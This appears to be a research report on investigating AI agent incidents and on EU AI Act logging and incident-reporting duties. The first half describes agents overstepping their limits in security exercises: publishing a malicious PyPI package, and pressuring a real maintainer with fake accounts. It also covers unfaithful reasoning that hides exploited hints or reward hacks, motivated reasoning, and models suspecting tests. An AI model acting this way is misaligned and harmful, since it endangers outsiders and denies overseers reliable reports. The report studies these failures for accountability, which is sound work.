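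Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

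This design is strong because the researchers inserted the cause themselves and so knew what it was. But a model can follow a hint without working anything out, whereas an agent that spends hours on a task has to write down much of its plan. The models tested are also old by now.

A 2026 incident raised the same problem with a newer model and a much longer task. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took part in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a secret. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic therefore reported on 30 July that Claude models had apparently attacked real targets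 because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

In September, after further tests, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its words alone. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly recognised only three results, about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

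The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the researchers told the model that the operators would not read the answer, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Still, an investigator who believed the reasoning would have concluded that the model was simply mistaken about where it was.

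Anthropic nevertheless trusts a model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Methods that read a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence in this case, and some can produce false explanations. The reasoning can also give investigators leads to check elsewhere.

### Summaries in place of the original

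Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave ordinary customers only summaries of their hosted models' reasoning, according to their documentation from 2025. All three companies also offered an encrypted form of the reasoning, which customers could not read but could pass back to the model to continue a task. Anthropic began providing only summaries with the Claude 4 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had returned the full text of its reasoning, as did DeepSeek's service.

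A summary of an agent's reasoning leaves things out, and it can also add text the agent never wrote. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated an attack that Mythos 5 carried out during one of its tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the attack with several models and looked at their summarised reasoning. Between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue, as did the original transcript. AISI believes the refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries, in response to the material it was asked to summarise. A reader who didn't know this would think the agent had refused and then gone ahead anyway.

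AISI had access to the full reasoning and used it for its analysis, but even the full text often didn't mention harm to real people or systems. In the re-created attacks, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained any explicit reasoning about such harm.

### Replaying the AISI incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, traces it to an exercise in which agents had to find a flag in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of these runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment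 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

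AISI's first report suggested several plausible causes: the agent was persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led it to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The records could not show which of these factors had led the agent to misbehave.

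In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), alongside the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues. The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was a simulated character. Agents continue long tasks from summaries of their earlier work, so the researchers could edit a summary to change what the model knew about that work.

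They produced a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. First they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, that the attack would affect real people and that it would not lead to the flag. One was an explicit statement that the maintainers were not authorised targets.

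The researchers let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the tool results, drawing on the original transcripts, so nothing reached the internet. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. They counted an attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

When left to work with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers questioned it directly at the same point, it usually answered, after about four clarifications, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

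The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with the 16 clarifications. The attack continued in only three of 25 runs. Even with so few runs, chance can't explain the difference, because 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of 86% or more, and three out of 25 with a rate between about 3% and 31%.

The replays provided evidence about cause that the transcript could not. From the transcript alone, the natural explanation was that the model had mistaken a real person for a fictional one. In the replays, correcting that mistake did not stop the attack, but an order to leave the person alone usually did. The order also told the model to undo what it had already done, and the researchers tested it only together with all the clarifications, so it is unclear whether a prohibition alone would have worked as well.

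The replays also do not explain why the attack began. Every version of the summary still contained a half-finished plan, a working fake account and a ranked list of next steps, so the model may have continued partly because it had already started. The researchers did not vary the task's difficulty either, one of the causes AISI had initially suggested.

Asking the model about its reasons was of limited use. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, which was correct. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that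 training rewarded it because it helped models finish tasks, but they lacked the training data to check.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the similar reasoning in its own incidents. Examples of this reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest version of AISI's theory.

### Two models with different causes

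Anthropic had also replayed its own incidents. It returned to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the PyPI package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. It abandoned its original route entirely only when a tool result stated unambiguously that the server was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

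In 90% of replays, the model stopped because of a reminder it had just read that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model had taken three turns since reading the reminder, it worked in only 40% of replays. Anthropic suspects that a model becomes harder to stop as it continues a course of action. A log showing that somebody told an agent the rules would therefore explain little unless it also showed when the agent was told.

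In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the task. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Such information made little difference to the other model, although both models' logs would look similar, showing an agent in a security exercise attacking an outsider.

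### What can defeat a replay

Replay takes many runs because results vary randomly. Mythos 5 acted outside its exercise in about 45% of Anthropic's replays from the point just before it committed to the PyPI plan. By a standard calculation, an investigator would need about 90 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop from that rate to 25%.

Variation also affects how an investigator should read the original run. In one incident, an unreleased Anthropic model realised that its target was real and stopped. In most replays the same model carried on, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck rather than restraint.

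A replay also requires the original model. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model in the Hugging Face case, and developers regularly replace public models with newer versions that may behave quite differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios similar to the AISI incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. An investigator who had only the successor might conclude that the incident was very unlikely to have happened.

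The outside world changes too. After the AISI incident, GitHub helped remove what the agents had left on its site, and the people the agents had contacted learned what had happened. If AISI had rerun the attack on the live internet, the conditions would have been different and the same people would have been endangered again. AISI therefore had to simulate the internet, and the simulator had to make up a response whenever a model tried something new.

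In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 9% of the replays that AISI checked, so its results are probably more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but AISI thinks this may be partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

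Developers can avoid some of these problems by planning ahead. Chen and colleagues stored a working copy of the system with every record in TraceElephant, so that an analyst could rerun a failure from any suspect step. Rerunning failures raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30% to 33%, about seven more failures out of 220. This gain may understate the value of rerunning, since the benchmark scores answers against labels that experts agreed on. If a rerun showed that the experts had picked the wrong step, the benchmark would count the analyst's correct answer as an error.

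The researchers also had full control of their systems. To replay the loan refusal, an investigator would need the payroll database as it stood on the day, the income-checking firm's old model and scaffolding, and the scoring firm's permission to run corrected figures through its model.

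## The EU AI Act's logging duties

A company that expects no dispute has little reason to keep detailed records of what its agents did. The EU's AI Act gives some companies a legal reason to keep records. It requires that certain AI systems log events automatically and that the companies behind them keep the logs.

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. The logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need a safety assessment by a third party, such as certain medical devices. The others are systems intended for a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, border control or judging whether a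 person can repay a loan. The logging duties don't normally cover a coding assistant, even if it causes serious damage.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the date. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use, while regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The delay gives businesses more time to prepare, since many of the technical standards they will rely on are unfinished.

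Older systems may have even longer to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a transitional rule for systems on the market before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026. The Act covers these systems only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A scoring agent that nobody altered could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Firms rarely leave agents unchanged for that long, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

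### What a system must be able to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may change so much that its original assessment no longer holds. It must also cover events relevant to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market and the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The logging is meant to ensure "a level of traceability" that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The Act does not define "traceability" or "event".

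The three purposes concern supervising a system over time. They do not include explaining one past decision to the person it affected, though Article 86 gives some people a separate right to an explanation.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It has no such list for credit decisions. Logs for biometric identification must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These records cover only the sequence of events and a little of the context. An investigator would learn that the system matched a face and that an officer confirmed it, but not why the system matched that face rather than a similar one.

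*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that prepares for Article 12 by installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs, response times and costs of calls to a language model. The company's developers also wanted the tool for finding bugs. *Engaged AI Governance* rates the result as only partly compliant, because the tool identified the customer organisation but not the individual who had checked an output. The Act requires that detail only for remote biometric identification, so its absence would not be a legal gap for any other product. If even a paper about compliance applies a stricter standard than the Act, firms may also log more than the Act requires, at least where a cheap tool can do the logging.

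### How the draft standards choose events

Article 12 leaves providers to decide which events are relevant, and two technical standards are meant to help them. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is more important legally because, if the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to build a logging system, and the European standard relies on it.

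Both documents are still drafts. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which contains prEN 18229-1, to their national members for enquiry in May 2026, with a warning that nobody should yet refer to it as a European Standard. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, has reached the final draft, the last stage before publication.

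The European draft standard gives providers a method for choosing which events to log, rather than a single list for every product. It ties general logging principles to "levels of traceability" and links events to the purposes in Article 12: analysing hazards, detecting substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and supporting the deployer. Providers must also continually reassess their choice of events. Because the standard builds on a companion standard for risk management, providers will probably log events related to the hazards they have thought of. If the income-checking firm never considered that its agent might confuse net with gross pay, it may have seen no reason to record which of the two the agent reported.

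*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft of the international standard. Under the draft, routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and human interventions trigger log entries. The entries include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft is most detailed on errors, including error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery. It also calls for links between log entries and the system's data flows and design decisions. It imposes no fixed format, but an annex offers a sample data structure that firms can adapt.

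A record of retries would help in some versions of the loan case. If the income-checking agent first found €4,200, failed a validation step and tried again, the record would show the earlier figure. If the agent picked the net figure without any step failing, the log would show a normal income check. Because the standard sets no fixed format, the three firms could all follow it and still produce logs that an investigator would have to join by hand.

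### Keeping the logs and showing them to authorities

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The retention period must suit the system's intended purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

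Six months would be long enough for an applicant who complains after three, but the duty preserves only what the system logged, which may not be a full transcript. If the developer of the underlying model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, the duty does not require that developer to keep its own copies of the agent's inputs and outputs.

Control of the logs usually depends on where the system runs. If the scoring firm runs its agent on its own servers and sends the bank only a number, the scoring firm holds the logs and the bank can keep only its own record of the exchange. If the bank runs the same software in its own data centre, the bank holds the logs. Control is less clear when a hosting company stores the logs, although a contractual right to retrieve them would arguably be enough.

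Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. As deployers, they also satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules. A bank may therefore have to keep its logs for years, while the income-checking firm, which is probably not a financial institution, can delete its own after six months.

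Article 21 requires providers of high-risk systems to give a competent authority access to the logs under their control when it makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a vaguer duty under Article 26 to cooperate in any action the authorities take concerning the system. None of these provisions entitles the bank to see the scoring firm's logs, or the applicant to see anyone's. An authority could ask each firm for its logs, so it may be the only party able to compare logs from across the chain. But if the income-checking agent is not high-risk, the authority cannot use Article 21 to obtain that agent's log, which is the only one that bears directly on the mistake.

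### Agreements between companies

A provider often builds its system from other companies' models and services and cannot log what happens inside them. Article 25 therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service or component it uses to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that this duty covers suppliers with no other role under the high-risk rules. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even under an open licence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

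The agreement between the provider and the supplier has to cover only what the provider needs to comply. If Article 12 requires a trace that continues through the supplier's component, the supplier must deliver that part of the trace, but it can promise much less if Article 12 requires only a list of events inside the provider's own system. The agreement therefore can't determine how much a log should contain, because its scope depends on what Article 12 requires.

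Under the same article, a company takes over a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information on known failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. Such access could in principle support a replay, but the original provider owes it for compliance, not to help investigate past decisions. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

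### The loan agents under the Act

The scoring agent is easy to classify. Annex III's high-risk list covers AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a credit agency that is the deployer even though a lender uses its scores to make the final loan decision. The scoring firm would likewise be the deployer of its agent, as well as its provider. The type of loan could matter, because the draft does not treat leisure and travel loans as essential services, but an agent intended for both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer would not change the scoring agent's classification.

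The bank's decision agent turns the score into a refusal, so it is also part of evaluating the applicant. Because the bank built the agent for its own use, the bank is both provider and deployer. If the bank replaced the agent with a simple comparison of two numbers, that step might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

The other two agents might be exempt from the logging duties. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one, if it doesn't profile people. Procedural tasks include sorting applications into fixed categories and turning unstructured documents into structured data. The intake agent sorts and forwards applications. The income-checking agent reads a payslip and returns a number, and its provider could describe this as extracting data. That provider might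 instead cite the fraud-detection exception, which covers tools for spotting forged income statements even if a lender later uses their output. This argument would be weaker, because fraud detection must be the tool's main purpose and the agent's job was to report an income.

Whether a system is high-risk also depends on how the firm markets it, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it in instructions, contracts and advertising. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses form part of the system's purpose. A firm whose sales examples feature banks would therefore not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding credit checks in its terms of service.

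However, the draft guidelines contain a rule against splitting a system to avoid high-risk classification. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as one system, and parts that might otherwise be exempt would lose their exemption. The rule expressly covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its results do not materially influence the individual case. The €2,400 went straight into the score, so under this rule the whole loan chain is probably high-risk.

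| Agent | If each firm assesses its own agent | If the chain counts as one system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, intake agent | Arguably exempt, so no logging duty | High-risk; the bank must build in logging and keep the logs it controls |
| Income-checking agent | Arguably exempt, so no logging duty | Part of the high-risk system; the system's provider needs a written agreement with the firm |
| Scoring agent | High-risk; the scoring firm logs its own system and keeps the logs | The same, plus a written agreement with the provider of the whole |
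| Bank, decision agent | High-risk; the bank logs it and keeps the logs under financial law | The same, as part of the larger system |

If each firm assesses its own agent, nobody has to record the exchange in which the intake agent sent the request "verify monthly income" to the income-checking agent and got back the figure €2,400. At most, the scoring firm's log would show that it received the figure from the bank. Article 25 also wouldn't require an agreement between the scoring firm and the income-checking firm, because the bank passes on the figure and the income-checking firm supplies nothing to the scoring firm.

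Treating the chain as one system closes this gap in theory, but someone has to be the provider of the whole system. The draft guidelines explain how to classify a combined system but don't settle who its provider is. The bank is the natural candidate because it connected the agents and uses the result in its own name. It would then have to ensure that the chain can log events, even though parts of it run on two other companies' servers. The bank might not have expected this duty when it bought an income check. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25. The final version of the classification guidelines, which will not bind the courts, is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

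### Two readings of traceability

Even if all four agents are high-risk and each produces a log, it is uncertain whether anyone must be able to connect the entries. A narrow reading of Article 12 requires only a list of relevant events, while a reading based on its purpose requires records linked well enough for someone to follow how the system reached its result.

The narrow reading follows the article's operative words, which require systems to "technically allow" the recording of events. The article does not mention decisions, reasons, links between entries or other companies' systems. It prescribes the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, and a court could infer that the drafters chose not to do so for other systems. The article also refers to "a level" of traceability, which implies that a low level is enough for some systems. Since a breach can lead to a fine,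 a provider could fairly object to a duty that it had to deduce from the article's purpose.

Supporters of the purposive reading can point to the wording of the same sentence. Logging must enable the recording of events "in order to ensure" traceability, so the recorded events are the means and traceability is the goal. On this reading, a log that nobody could use to trace the system's functioning would fail even if every entry were relevant. Recital 71, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes it as saying that comprehensible information about how systems perform is essential to traceability. But recitals create no duties of their own, and on logs, this one only repeats that systems should record events automatically.

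The cross-references in Article 12 provide a better argument for logging what agents exchange. Logging is meant partly to help the provider monitor its system under Article 72, which requires the provider to analyse, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. The scoring firm could hardly analyse how its agent interacts with income-checking agents if its log did not show where the income figures came from. The Act's definition of intended purpose also includes the specific context and conditions of use. For an agent sold to work in a chain, the chain is part of that context, so traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" should arguably cover what the agent receives and passes on.

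Some papers already treat the purposive reading as settled. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that reconstructing the chain of authorisation is a legal obligation for high-risk agents, although it observes that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the architecture open. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that checks a firm's documents for compliance gaps. The software flags a log as deficient if it lacks "mandatory" fields such as an operator's identity, if entries are not linked to inputs and outputs, or if they do not identify the system version precisely enough to reproduce a result. An investigator would want all of these, but Article 12 does not list any of them for an ordinary high-risk system.

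The purposive reading is the more persuasive one within a single system. If the bank's chain counts as one system, four unconnected lists would hardly make its functioning traceable, and the bank should at least record which income check fed which score. The argument is much weaker between separately classified systems, because Article 12 sets requirements for each high-risk system and nothing in it puts a provider in breach for having task numbers that do not match another company's. Whether the law requires linkage therefore depends largely on how the chain is classified. The duties do not yet apply, so courts have had no occasion to rule on any of this.

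A linked record is technically feasible, at least inside one organisation. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose one for software development, where several agent sessions may contribute to a single code change. Each session produces a log of the prompts, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. When the change is complete, a signed statement identifies the sessions that contributed to it and contains a digital fingerprint of each log. For the loan, the refusal would replace the code change. Two limits of the design would matter there. The field naming the session that started another is optional, and the signature reveals edits but does not prevent deletion. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe the components but report no results from using them.

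Under either reading, the logs need to show little more than the sequence of events, the links between them and some of the context. An agent's recorded reasoning might count as an event, but Article 12 does not clearly require a provider to log it, and a provider that rents a model may receive only a summary of that reasoning. Article 25 bases the help a supplier owes on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". As long as leading developers give customers summaries, a supplier can argue that a summary meets that standard.

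### Findings that need more than a list of events

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI do high-risk work together. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was supposed to do what. It proposes that logs also record shifts of authority between people and systems, a system's intended and actual roles, points of human oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares.

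These additions would help show what each agent had the authority to do, which ordinary logs record poorly. In the loan case, a field for the declared role could show whether the intake agent was supposed to compare the €2,400 with the €4,200 on the application. But the claim that a log without these additions fails Article 12 goes further than the article's text. Only the rules on biometric identification require a log to name the people who verified a result, which suggests that logs for other systems may omit even that. The proposal also concerns people working with AI, whereas in the loan case the agents passed work to each other with no person involved.

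Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks the more basic question of when a record can establish a legally relevant fact. He limits himself to yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company or whether an agent's delegated authority was still valid when it acted. He argues that a record can support such a finding only if it classifies the events in legally relevant terms and shows the relation between them that the finding depends on.

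His main example involves two agents in one firm. One may read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own. The firm has broken the rules only if information from the documents reached the trading desk, and even a tamper-proof log of the two actions cannot show whether it did. The loan case has an equivalent relation, between the agent's income check and the income figure behind the 41, and an equivalent classification, of that figure as net or gross.

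Put this way, the criterion is close to a truism, since nobody can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. Janssen acknowledges that it may be trivial if the logs firms already keep contain the necessary information. He has planned an experiment that would give one group of experts a bare log, another a log that also traces where information came from, and a third a fully classified record. If the group with the bare log answered questions about relations as well as the group with the full record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial for such cases. He has not yet reported results.

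Janssen's legal conclusion is more cautious than the interaction-trace paper's and fits the text better. He writes that Article 12, on its face, does not require firms to classify events or connect them, and that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty. He finds a stronger basis in Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene and override it. A firm whose records cannot show whether someone was able to intervene will struggle to prove that its oversight was effective. This gives firms an indirect reason to keep better records. But Article 14 is about people supervising a system while it runs, and a bank could give its staff a good live view of the chain without storing enough for an investigator to reconstruct a refusal months later.

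Solozobov expects that having evidence scattered among agents will also make it harder to comply with Article 12. His suggested protocol for tracing work from one agent to the next might help, but he has not yet specified it formally.

Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, makes the most direct criticism of how the Act treats chains. Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, argues that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions, but each sees only its own side, and the Act has no mechanism for pooling their findings. The Act also gives deployers no framework for stating, before they buy an agent, what logging they expect.

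The Act's text supports her on both points. Article 25 requires an agreement between a provider and its suppliers but gives a company that is only a deployer no right to one. A bank that only subscribed to the income-checking and scoring services would have to negotiate for their logs. Her claim that providers cannot reconstruct which agents took part is too broad for the loan case, because the bank called both outside firms itself and knows who they were. The claim would hold if the income-checking agent had passed the payslip to a fourth company's agent without telling the bank.

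Nugteren welcomes the Commission's plan to assess linked agents as one system but notes that it works only when the configuration serves a listed high-risk purpose, as the loan chain does. Agents that interact by chance while working for different companies may not meet that condition, and ordinary agents can influence a high-risk decision from further up the chain without anyone having a duty to examine their combined effect. She recommends that, after pilots, the European standards bodies develop standards for verifiable agent identifiers, authentication and logging across providers. The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1 has separate clauses on hazards, modifications, monitoring and biometric identification, but none on interactions between different providers' systems.

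## Duties to report and investigate AI incidents

Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell an authority what went wrong, usually within days, and some also require it to find out why. A logging duty doesn't require anyone to explain the records, so the bank and the scoring firm could keep perfect logs of the loan refusal for years and never ask why an agent reported €2,400.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

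Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

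The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or broke EU law in a way that harmed people across several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first, and Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete one. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident did not have a good set of transcripts until a month after the attack, so a provider could probably report within 15 days what its agents did, but not always why they did it.

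Article 73 does not list what a report must contain or require the provider to attach logs, though an authority can request them under Article 21. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, a restriction that helps keep replay possible.

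The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "altering" broadly, to include software updates, configuration changes, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. But the rule binds only the provider of the high-risk system. If the scoring firm rents its model, the developer could retire that model the next day. It is also unclear whether a provider breaks the rule by letting its usual deletion schedule run, because the article prohibits altering the system, with no mention of losing records of what the system did.

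A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities, and the draft sets a 24-hour limit for this. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The bank would therefore have to alert the scoring firm, but not the income-checking firm if that firm's agent was not high-risk.

The refused loan would probably not lead to a report. The case is almost the same as the draft's example of indirect causation, in which a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. But the result must also be one of the four harms, and the draft counts breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale, so a single refusal would not qualify. If the income-checking agent misread every payslip from one country, and the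 bank turned away most people who worked there, the case would be closer to another of the draft's examples, a system that excludes people with names from a certain region.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. This would apply, for example, to a recruitment agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold. The regulation leaves many systems provided by financial institutions to national authorities. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data, give access to the system and explain it, and can appoint outside experts to help. These powers would help an investigator, but the AI Office has them to check compliance with the Act, and a retention order can preserve only data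 that still exists.

### Whether the duty applies yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. White & Case also notes that the delay does not cover duties outside that chapter. A provider might therefore have to investigate an incident in a system that the Act does not yet require to keep logs.

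However, the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, so Article 73 covers nothing before then. The counterargument is that legislators could have postponed Article 73 too and chose not to. The provider's argument seems stronger, because a company can hardly owe a duty for a class of systems whose definition does not yet apply, but the text doesn't settle the question. Providers of systems already on the market have a further defence under the transitional rule.

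The guidance also seems to be only a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its notice, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025). In early December 2026, the Commission's website still described the guidance as a draft.

### More than one system, more than one event

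Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single faulty system and a single event. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement between the companies. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems also reacted to one another, and share prices fell within minutes. Falsified data fed to networked AI systems could cause cascading power cuts. In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless, so Claude never had the full context. The Russian network Pravda planted propaganda that several AI models then repeated as fact.

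The phrase "directly or indirectly" partly answers this objection. The draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Under this test, the income-checking agent's error can be a cause of the refusal even though two other agents acted afterwards. The draft's examples of indirect causes all involve one AI system, but the Act does not limit the phrase to such cases. The test fails when either of two errors would have caused the harm on its own. It also requires an incident or malfunction, and each fuel-pricing algorithm may have worked exactly as its owner intended. However, the draft counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident, which might cover the interaction between the algorithms.

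Most of the cases would fall outside Article 73 however the Commission worded its guidance. The Act's high-risk list does not include fuel pricing or share trading, and a general-purpose model such as Claude does not become high-risk merely because criminals misuse it. Higher fuel prices are also not clearly one of the four harms. AI that controls a power grid can be high-risk, but the draft guidance leaves most incidents in critical infrastructure to other EU reporting laws and keeps only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

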